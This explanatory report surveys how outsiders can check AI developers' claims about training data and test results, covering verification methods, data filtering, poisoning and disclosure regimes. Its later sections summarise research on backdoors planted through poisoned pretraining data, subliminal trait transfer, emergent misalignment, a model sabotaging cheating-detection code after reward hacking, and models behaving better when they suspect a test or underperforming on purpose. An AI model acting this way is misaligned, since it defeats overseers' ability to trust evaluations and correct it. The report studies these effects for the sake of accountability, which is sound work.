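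The seed makes it hard to invent a false training history for a finished model. If the developer swaps one document, the seed changes, and so does the order of all the data. The developer therefore can't design documents to push the weights in a desired direction, because it doesn't know in advance what the weights will be when the model trains on each document.

The test in step 6 relies on short-term memorisation. The verifier measures how much better the model predicts an item than it predicts the items that were set aside:

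memorisation = average loss on the items set aside − loss on the item

For example, if the average loss on the held-out items stays at 3.2 while the loss on a training item falls from 3.2 to 3.0 during its segment, that item's memorisation rises from 0 to 0.2. This effect then fades. Membership inference relies on what remains of it at the end of training, but this verifier can measure it just after the model has trained on the item, and can average over thousands of items.

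Choi and colleagues tried four ways of cheating on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters.

| Attack | What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide the other run's early data | The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier segments |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints to smooth out the jump | The invented checkpoints show no fresh memory of their data |
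| Subtraction | Skips some of the listed data | Too many items show no sign of memorisation |
| Addition | Trains on undisclosed data as well | The weights change too much, or a repeated segment ends in a different place |

Subtraction lowers precision, and the verifier can detect it with little compute by running the memorisation test on a sample of the listed items. Addition lowers recall, which is harder to check because the verifier can't run the test on items she doesn't have. To detect addition, she has to rerun the segment of training that used the undisclosed items.

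The new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training when the verifier examined 1% of the data. This excludes repeating segments of the training. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so repeating one would add about 5.6% of the original computation.

The method's main weakness is detecting small additions of undisclosed data. The smallest addition tested was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, which is nearly 200 times the size of a 130,000-token novel. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations. It could show that a developer had trained on a large undisclosed collection of code, but it couldn't confirm a novelist's suspicion that one book is missing from the list.

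The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before training begins. This gap is growing because developers now use reinforcement learning for much of their post-training. The verifier needs similar hardware and full access to the data and weights, so she would have to be one of the vetted parties discussed earlier.

### How much a verifier has to repeat

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier repeats *n* segments chosen at random, the chance that she finds at least one false segment is

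1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the developer used undisclosed data in 1% of them. If a verifier repeats 300 segments chosen at random, her chance of including at least one of those is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. If the developer used undisclosed data in only one segment, her chance falls to 3%, and she would have to repeat 9,500 segments to reach 95%. Random checks can therefore catch widespread cheating, but they will probably miss a single hidden item unless the verifier repeats most of the run.

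The formula also assumes that the developer can't predict which segments the verifier will choose. *SciCheck* (2026) enforces this by having the developer commit to its checkpoints with a Merkle tree before anyone draws the segments. The draw uses a number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the next code in a public blockchain.

The verifier also has to be able to tell a false segment from an honest one when repeating it. *OVIG* (2026) explains that even an honest repetition can end with slightly different weights, because chips round numbers slightly differently and may add them in a different order. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a developer may be able to hide a small addition within that tolerance.

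### Newer methods for checking training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that runs on the developer's computers and records every step of training instead of widely spaced checkpoints. It saves a hash of each batch of data and a short fingerprint of the weights before and after training on that batch. Each record includes a code from the previous one, so nobody can remove a step later without breaking the chain. The software also repeats a random 1% of the steps while training continues.

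In their comparison, the older memorisation method couldn't reliably detect added data, but the new one could. The new method made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The largest model had 2 billion parameters and was trained on two graphics chips. That is large for an academic experiment but far smaller than a frontier training run, which uses tens of thousands of chips.

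The sampling formula still applies. If the software repeats each training step with a probability of 1%, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 steps that used undisclosed data, but only a 1% chance if there was just one such step. A novel could fit into a single step, so even this method would probably miss it.

The method also depends on software that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption may be safe enough for the academic competitions they have in mind, but it is much riskier for a company with skilled engineers and billions of dollars at stake. The verifier must also know the model's initial state, because the record, like AIBoMGen's, doesn't cover earlier training.

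A zero-knowledge proof would require less trust. It lets the developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data in it. The developer expresses the calculation as a large set of equations, commits to the hidden values and produces a proof that the equations hold. Checking the proof is much faster than repeating the calculation, and a false proof would almost certainly fail the check.

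However, proving every step of training is extremely slow. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that needed up to a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, one step for a model with a trillion parameters could take more than a day, and a training run has many thousands of steps. They also cite a more optimistic 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

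Some researchers reduce the work by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only the small set of weights that a company adjusts when it adapts an existing model. Its proofs show that each batch came from a committed dataset and that the updates followed the stated procedure. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an institution such as a hospital certifies a dataset. Users of a model then get a proof linking each answer to that dataset, though the proof doesn't rule out that the model was also trained on other data.

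### Checking evaluation results

Precision and recall matter for test results too. A verifier may want to know whether the developer ran a reported test and whether it left out other runs. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, so its true score is 50%. If the developer runs the test 20 times and reports only the best run, the score will typically be about 59%, which is misleading even if every answer in that run is genuine. The gain would usually be smaller for real models, because they often give the same answer each time.

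Zero-knowledge proofs are more practical for tests than for training, because answering a question takes far less computation than training a model. The developer commits to the model's weights and then proves that this model gave the reported answers. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per answer, a test with 1,000 short answers would take 250 hours on one machine. Long agent tasks would take far longer, because the model may produce many thousands of tokens in each.

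Random checks can reduce the time spent on proofs. The developer could commit to all 1,000 answers and then prove only 100 that the verifier picks at random, which would take 25 hours instead of 250. If 3% of the answers were false, the verifier would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. She would be less likely to notice a handful of false answers, but these would change the average by less than one point.

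*zkLLMPoT* (2026) warns that a trainer who knows the test data in advance can fit the model to them. Its protocol therefore requires the trainer to commit to the model before anyone chooses the test data. The trainer then proves how well the committed model predicts the data, without revealing the model's weights. However, a low prediction error may be weak evidence about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

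Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip produces an attestation by hashing the program and signing the hash with a key from its manufacturer. To run a test without either side seeing the other's data, the developer would supply encrypted weights and the evaluator would supply encrypted questions. Both would check the attestation before releasing their decryption keys. The program would then run the test and sign the scores along with hashes of the model and the questions.

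Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this kind in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and used it to run standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that the chip's protected mode usually slowed a language model's responses by less than 7%. The slowdown was close to zero for the largest model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, so the protection must also cover the connections between them.

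Testing a model inside a protected area of a processor requires more trust than a zero-knowledge proof, because everyone has to rely on the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from these protected areas on current Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer would have when testing a model in its own data centre. It would be safer to run these tests in a building that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls alone.

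Neither technique shows that the tested model is the one customers use, so a developer could test a cautious version and sell another. To rule this out, the service would have to attest to the hash of its weights with each answer, or an inspector would have to compare the weights on its servers with the tested ones. An evaluator also has to control how often the program runs, or have it number and sign every run, to stop the developer from reporting only the best result.

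### Which claims outsiders can check

| Claim | Method | What it assumes | Readiness for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on this document | Membership inference | Well-matched unused documents and a similar reference model | Too unreliable for most single documents; better for large collections |
| The developer trained on this marked text | Planted marker | The author chose the marker at random, and it survived data cleaning | Usable for new works, if the model saw the marker often enough and outsiders can query its probabilities |
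| This item is on the developer's list | Merkle proof | The person has the same version of the file | Ready, but it proves nothing about training |
| The developer trained on the listed data | Memorisation tests and repeated segments | The verifier can see the data and weights, and the data existed before training | Tested on models of up to about 1 billion parameters |
| The developer trained on nothing else | Random repetition of recorded steps | The record covers the whole history of the model, and nobody tampered with the recorder | Tested up to 2 billion parameters; likely to miss a single book |
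| This model produced these test answers | Zero-knowledge proof | The developer committed to the model before it knew the questions | Shown at 13 billion parameters; slow for long tasks |
| This model produced these test answers | Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer is honest, and nobody attacked the machine physically | Fast at 70 billion parameters; closest to practical use |
| The developer reported every test run | Signed and numbered runs | All testing takes place on the monitored system | Feasible for tests an evaluator controls, but not for a developer's private ones |

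## What item-level records reveal about risk

An outsider with complete and accurate records would still have to work out whether the model is dangerous. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, consider training data a good place to look because developers can remove harmful content before a model learns from it, whereas safety tests come after training. They propose requiring developers above a certain threshold to disclose their datasets to a third-party evaluator, but concede that some behaviours may not trace clearly to specific training examples. How much an evaluator could learn from the data therefore depends on the kind of risk.

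### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Item-level records have been most clearly useful in the search for illegal images. Because LAION-5B was a public list of links, the Stanford researchers who found child sexual abuse images in it didn't have to ask any AI company for access. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how they compared codes computed from the images with codes of known abuse images. Cryptographic hashes found exact copies, and Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which gives similar pictures similar codes, could also find altered ones. The researchers then used automatic classifiers and searches for neighbouring images to find more suspected abuse images.

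The researchers didn't look at the abuse images themselves. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed them where possible, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023) reports more than 3,200 suspected images and over 1,000 confirmed ones.

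Fortune (2023) reported that LAION, the nonprofit behind the list, took down its datasets, which indexed about 5.8 billion images. 404 Media reported that LAION later released a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched its partners' lists, including 1,008 that the Stanford team had found. The removed links were about one in 2.6 million, so a random sample of 3,000 links would have had about a 0.1% chance of including one. Someone writing a summary of the dataset could have reported them only after noticing them, and finding them required checking the whole list against a database of known images.

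*MILD* records would support only part of this search, because they don't include a PhotoDNA code. A developer could compute that code for every image and show it only to child protection groups.

The LAION study established that the images were in the data, which is serious whatever a model learned from them. How much they contributed to what image generators can do is less clear. The Stanford group thought they probably had an influence, but a model can also combine what it learned from separate, lawful pictures. Cretu and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter precaution, removing all pictures of children from the training data, though current detectors missed some. Using a harmless stand-in for the forbidden images, the researchers found that people could still get the stand-in from the resulting model with only a few more attempts. A list with no known illegal images is therefore weak evidence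 that a model can't produce new ones.

### Training without hazardous text

The most direct way to find out what a set of documents contributes to a model is to retrain the model without them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biological knowledge related to weapons by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with the relevant text and some without it.

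Their filter began with a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, applied to a corpus of over 400 million documents, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the main corpus, or some 34 million documents. Most of these were surely harmless. If 25,000 of them were hazardous, for example, that would be about one in 1,350. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents, and it cleared almost half of them. An outsider who searched a list of titles for alarming words would get a similarly large number of false alarms, and couldn't resolve them without reading the text.

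O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with fairly harmless questions about dual-use biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

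The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant text, more than ten times as many as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. But when a prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered one. A list of training data therefore gives less reassurance about an agent that can search the web.

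Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect at Anthropic. Filtering reduced a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over chance, with no significant loss on harmless tests.

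A developer could truthfully report that its classifier was 95% accurate, and readers still wouldn't know whether the filter had worked. The classifier that Chen and colleagues found best at separating harmful from harmless sample documents took too much compute to run on everything, so they tried using it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differed too much from their samples, which a language model had written.

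A record for each document may also be too coarse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its training documents, which a catalogue would have labelled as English. In their experiments, they used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens. An unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computation to predict medical text as well as their largest document-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, and over 7,000 times less to match the token-filtered model of the same size.

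Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. Most of the drop came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost no drop, so the description "we removed viral proteins" would mislead readers about which predictions got worse.

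The loss was also cheap to reverse, as fine-tuning the largest model on the removed sequences restored its performance for about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* would cost roughly $50 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues consider that a big condition, since the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Still, the fine-tuning used only 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original training data. For a model whose weights anyone can download, a clean pretraining record does not show what later users have added.

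Filtering also depends on labels, and labels for billions of documents will include mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering with methods that confine unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the model. When some labels were wrong or missing, these methods removed more of the knowledge than filtering did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering a large dataset is also expensive and can lower its quality.

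These studies show that a relatively small part of the training data can strongly affect a model's specialised knowledge. They also suggest what to ask a developer for: the filter's rules, the share of documents it removed, a sample of its mistakes, and test results for models trained with and without it. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "are incredibly secretive". Developers could make most of these details public, but should share the list of removed documents only with vetted experts.

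### How few poisoned documents it takes

Filters for hazardous biology remove millions of documents, but an attacker may need only a few hundred to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tried to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

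The sampling formula shows how unlikely an inspector would be to find one by chance. The first two rows of this table assume 250 poisoned documents in corpora the size of those used in *Deep Ignorance* and for Inkling (at 1,000 tokens per item). The third row uses the links that LAION removed.

| Items in the corpus | Harmful items | Chance that a random sample of 3,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
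|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 250 | 0.19% | 4.8 million |
| 45 billion | 250 | 0.002% | 540 million |
| 5.8 billion | 2,236 | 0.12% | 7.8 million |

Reading 4.8 million documents at one a minute would take a person about 40 years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognise the poisoned one. Gibberish would stand out, and a program could probably find it faster than a person could, but an attacker can use text that looks ordinary.

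The backdoor in this study was simple, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the post-training that turns a model into a product. When they continued pretraining another model on clean data, a similar backdoor slowly weakened. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then put the models through clean post-training. With one kind of trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. With another kind of trigger, even the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

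In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a poisoning rate of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, far more than 250 documents would contain. If the poisoned documents were of average length, a random sample of 3,000 documents would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at a rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the study by Souly and colleagues. At that rate, the chance that the inspector's sample includes a poisoned document falls to 1.5%.

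Test results would not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The poisoned models almost never ran the command without the trigger. Even complete item-level results would look normal unless an item happened to contain the trigger.

Records of the training data become much more useful once somebody has noticed a model behaving strangely. If an agent runs an unexpected command containing a web address, an investigator with a searchable corpus can find every document that mentions the address and see where and when the developer collected it. She can then warn other developers who used the same pages. A *MILD* list wouldn't be enough for this search.

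### Harmless-looking data that changes behaviour

When a model learns weapons knowledge or a backdoor, the corpus contains relevant text, but some experiments suggest that a model can acquire a bad disposition from data in which a careful reader would find nothing wrong.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of its answers before this training and in more than 60% afterwards. They repeated the experiment with a model that tended to give harmful answers, this time also removing numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions,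 while the original model gave none.

The trait seems to transfer because the teacher and student started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small step of training on a teacher's outputs moves such a student towards the teacher in general, whatever the outputs are about. When the two models came from different families, the trait mostly didn't transfer. A follow-up by Schrodi and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), found that a small number of tokens account for most of the effect, and that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppresses it. These results make the effect look fragile, though developers often train a model on the outputs of a closely related one.

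An auditor could read all of these numbers and find no mention of owls in them. A provenance record that named the teacher and the student's starting model would help her far more, because she could then test the teacher for unwanted traits.

Emergent misalignment is a different effect, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

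In this case an inspector could have seen that something was wrong with the code, but she would probably have predicted a model that writes bad code, not one that expresses views about enslaving humans. In a control experiment, the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the same kind of code didn't cause the broader misbehaviour. An inspector whose records included the code but not the requests couldn't have told the two datasets apart.

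Other researchers have replicated the basic result. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, in models with as few as 500 million parameters (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The effect is real but often reversible. Most of these datasets were largely bad examples that researchers had written for the purpose.

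Emergent misalignment can also arise in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in programming environments where it could cheat to earn its reward. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage cheating-detection code 12% of the time. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated but behaved much better in other ways. A useful record of reinforcement learning would therefore have to keep the instructions, transcript and reward together.

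O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of why filtering works for some risks and not for others. They note that removing toxic text hasn't reliably made models safer and has sometimes made them easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies, because a model can learn those from almost any part of its training data. If they are right, a list of training items is much more informative about a model's knowledge than about its behavior.

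### From an output back to the training data

Data attribution tries to find the training items responsible for a given model output. OLMoTrace does a simple version of this by searching the training data for matching words. It can show that a sentence was in the training data, but not that the model wrote it for that reason. The search may also find thousands of sources for a common phrase and none for a harmful answer written in new words.

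Influence functions try to estimate cause and effect. They ask how much less likely an output would have been if the developer had left out a certain item. The usual approximation is

influence of item *z* ≈ *g*<sub>output</sub><sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>*z*</sub>

Here *g*<sub>*z*</sub> is the gradient of the loss on the item, which determines how training on it changes each of the model's weights, and *g*<sub>output</sub> is the gradient of the loss on the output. *H* describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so its inverse reduces the contribution of directions in which the loss curves sharply. A positive result means that the item made the output more likely.

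For example, take a model with only two weights and ignore *H*. If the output's gradient is (2, 1) and item A's is (3, 0), A's influence is 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. If item B's gradient is (−1, 1), its influence is −1, so training on B made the output slightly less likely.

A real model has billions of weights, and *H* would have a row and a column for each of them, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They scored only selected texts, because calculating a gradient for every item takes about as much computation as training on the whole corpus again. In small models, the most influential texts often shared words with the output. In the largest, they tended to share its theme, and the influence was spread over many texts. Grosse and colleagues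 also found, as Rathi and Radford point out, that influence can vary a lot between tokens of the same document.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang and colleagues later covered an entire 160-billion-token corpus for an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method was better than keyword search at finding texts that changed the model's output, but keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the fact in question. Someone tracing the source of a false claim about herself may care more about the text that states it, while a safety researcher who wants to change the model needs the text that influenced it.

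Training-data attribution can suggest which items to examine, but it can't yet prove that a particular document caused a particular act by the model. The surest test is to retrain the model without the document, but almost nobody can afford to do that at frontier scale. Influence functions, one attribution method, require the model's weights and the full text of the training data, so only the developer or a vetted party could use them on a closed model.

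### What transcripts add to test scores

Item-level test records have already exposed broken questions and cheating. They can also show why a model failed a test of dangerous skills, which affects how reassuring the failure should be.

Suppose a model gets ten difficult laboratory tasks and scores zero. The transcripts might show that it refused six tasks, completed four of the five steps in three others, and misunderstood the last one. Someone who could get around the refusals or do the missing step would find this model much more helpful than its score suggests. Another model might score zero because it misunderstood all ten tasks. A transcript can also contain reasoning about failing on purpose, though a model may underperform without writing down why.

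Both scores and transcripts become weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability by showing models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the two apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans and 0.5 for guessing.

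There is some evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that such thoughts reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use. Anthropic reported a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, and when researchers suppressed its internal signs of this awareness, it sometimes behaved worse.

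An invented example shows the possible size of the error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks that it takes for real and in 0.1% of those that it takes for tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, its rate of misbehaviour under testing will be

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

Suppose a model misbehaves in about 0.5% of 1,000 tests, but writes in 800 of the transcripts that it is probably in a test. An evaluator with the transcripts could partly correct for this by setting those 800 aside. She would find about 4 cases of misbehaviour in the other 200, a rate of 2%, which is the model's true rate in use if it never mistakes real work for a test. An average score doesn't allow that correction. Even with transcripts, a model that recognised the tests without writing down its suspicion would still look safer than it is. Transcripts from real use avoid much of this problem, but collecting them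 intrudes considerably on users' privacy.

### Which records bear on which risks

| Risk | Most useful record | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal images in the training data | A code for every image, checked against databases of known images | Strong for known images, as LAION-5B showed; weak for new ones |
| Knowledge that helps someone make weapons | The filter's rules and mistakes, with tests of models trained with and without it | Good for models of up to about 7 billion parameters; much weaker once users can fine-tune the model or supply the text |
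| A backdoor from poisoned web pages | A searchable corpus with the source and date of each page | Good for investigating a known backdoor; very weak for finding an unknown one by sampling |
| A hidden trait from a teacher model | The names and versions of the teacher and the student's starting model | Good in experiments with closely related models; untested in frontier training |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | Training examples with their instructions and rewards, and tests of unrelated behaviour | The effect is well replicated, but nobody can reliably predict it from the examples alone |
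| A harmful answer of unknown origin | The full text of the training data and the model's weights | Strong for copied wording; only suggestive for influence, tested up to 52 billion parameters |
| Misbehaviour in real use | Transcripts from tests and real use, with any remarks about being tested | Strong when they show misbehaviour; weak as proof that there is none |

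## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

A record that reveals a risk helps only if somebody acts on it. Sceptics of disclosure think a developer can publish everything the law requires and still build its next model in exactly the same way. Shen and colleagues describe three gaps that could lead to this result.

The specification gap is the difference between what lawmakers want to achieve and what they require developers to disclose. For example, a law meant to protect personal data may only require developers to state whether they used any. Even disclosing the right records may not achieve the goal. A representative dataset does not guarantee an unbiased model, and a developer can train an unbiased model without one by giving extra weight to under-represented groups. Similarly, if courts decide that training on copyrighted works is fair use, a novelist who finds her book on a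 disclosed list of training data will have no claim over that use.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires companies to disclose and what they publish. Even an accurate disclosure may not change behaviour, and this is the impact gap.

### The history of US food labels

Supporters of AI disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues treat the history of those labels as a warning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard labels in 1973, after consumers asked for better information about processed food. The FDA shares oversight with the Department of Agriculture, which defines some claims differently, and the Federal Trade Commission, which handles deceptive advertising.

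In 1994 the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both food agencies have since stopped random checks. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims. Federal law allows competitors, but not consumers, to sue. For example, the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own health claims.

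These figures measure how often labels were wrong, not whether labelling changed what companies put in food. They are still discouraging for AI, because a laboratory can check a juice label by measuring the vitamins in the carton, but nobody can reliably work out what was in a training set from the finished model.

The incentives to disclose may also be worse for AI developers. In California, a developer that discloses too little risks a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, but detailed disclosure makes it easier for authors to sue the developer. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

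Enforcement can also encourage overly broad disclosure. After US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies are less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than too little. A developer could likewise declare that all its models may contain copyrighted works and personal data, which would probably be true but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

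Disclosure changes a company's behavior only if readers understand it, can switch to an alternative, and put pressure on the company to improve. US home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which haven't stopped predatory lending. People who object to a chatbot's training data may have no alternative, because most developers train on as much of the web as they can.

All this is a strong argument against expecting ordinary users to read records of training data. It is a weaker argument against records meant for specialists. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for everyone else.

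### Orr's objection to lists

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that more detailed disclosure of a dataset's contents may not make developers accountable, because it doesn't explain why they chose those contents. Developers don't reveal how their crawlers find and prioritise new pages. Research on crawlers suggests that these methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr adds that developers usually write their documentation after building the dataset, as a tidy story in which each step follows from the last. Readers then can't see which alternatives the developer rejected, and have little to contest.

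Suppose a filter keeps only pages that a model rates as "educational" and removes most posts from a forum for nurses. A list of the remaining pages wouldn't show the removed posts, the rating or who chose the threshold. Orr is right that someone who wanted to challenge the decision would need all three. The records of development decisions that the provenance camp proposes would help more than a longer list.

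Many people can act on a disclosure of training data without knowing the developer's reasons for using it. An illustrator can ask for payment without knowing why a developer wanted her drawings, and people didn't need to know why LAION had collected links to abuse images to demand their removal. A developer can also invent a respectable reason afterwards more easily than a list that matches its data.

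### Why averages misled investors

The closest precedent for item-level disclosure is loan-by-loan reporting in securitisation, where a lender pools thousands of loans and sells bonds that pay investors from the borrowers' repayments. The bonds are divided into classes called tranches. If borrowers default, the junior tranche loses money first, which protects the senior ones.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, US rules required only summary statistics about each pool of securitized loans, such as the distribution of borrowers' credit scores. *Asset-Level Transparency and the (E)valuation of Asset-Backed Securities* (Neilson, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) explains that such statistics hide "risk layering", the combination of several weaknesses in one loan.

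In this invented example, two pools each have 1,000 mortgages of equal size. Half the borrowers in each pool have low credit scores, and half paid small deposits. The default rate is 2% for loans with neither weakness, 5% for loans with one, and 20% for loans with both.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Low score and small deposit | 0 | 500 |
| Low score only | 500 | 0 |
| Small deposit only | 500 | 0 |
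| Neither weakness | 0 | 500 |
| **Expected defaults** | **50 (5%)** | **110 (11%)** |

If the lender recovers half of each defaulted loan, pool A loses 2.5% of its value and pool B loses 5.5%. A senior tranche with protection against the first 4% of losses is safe in pool A but loses money in pool B. An investor who saw only the average score and deposit couldn't tell the pools apart.

The official US inquiry blamed the crisis on excessive borrowing and risky investments as well as poor information, and rating agencies had been far too optimistic about these bonds. Still, Neilson and colleagues found that even years later, before the new rules took effect in 2016, pools with more hidden risk layering had more defaults, yet investors didn't demand higher yields for them.

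### What issuers report and how investors use it

Schedule AL of the SEC's 2014 rules (Regulation AB II) lists the data that issuers must disclose for bonds backed by residential and commercial mortgages, car loans, car leases and other debt securities. For each loan, the issuer reports the borrower's credit quality, the collateral and how the loan is performing. Of the 270 data points for a home mortgage, 165 apply only in certain circumstances, such as when the interest rate can change. Issuers file the data in a standard machine-readable format when they offer the bonds, then update it in regular reports.

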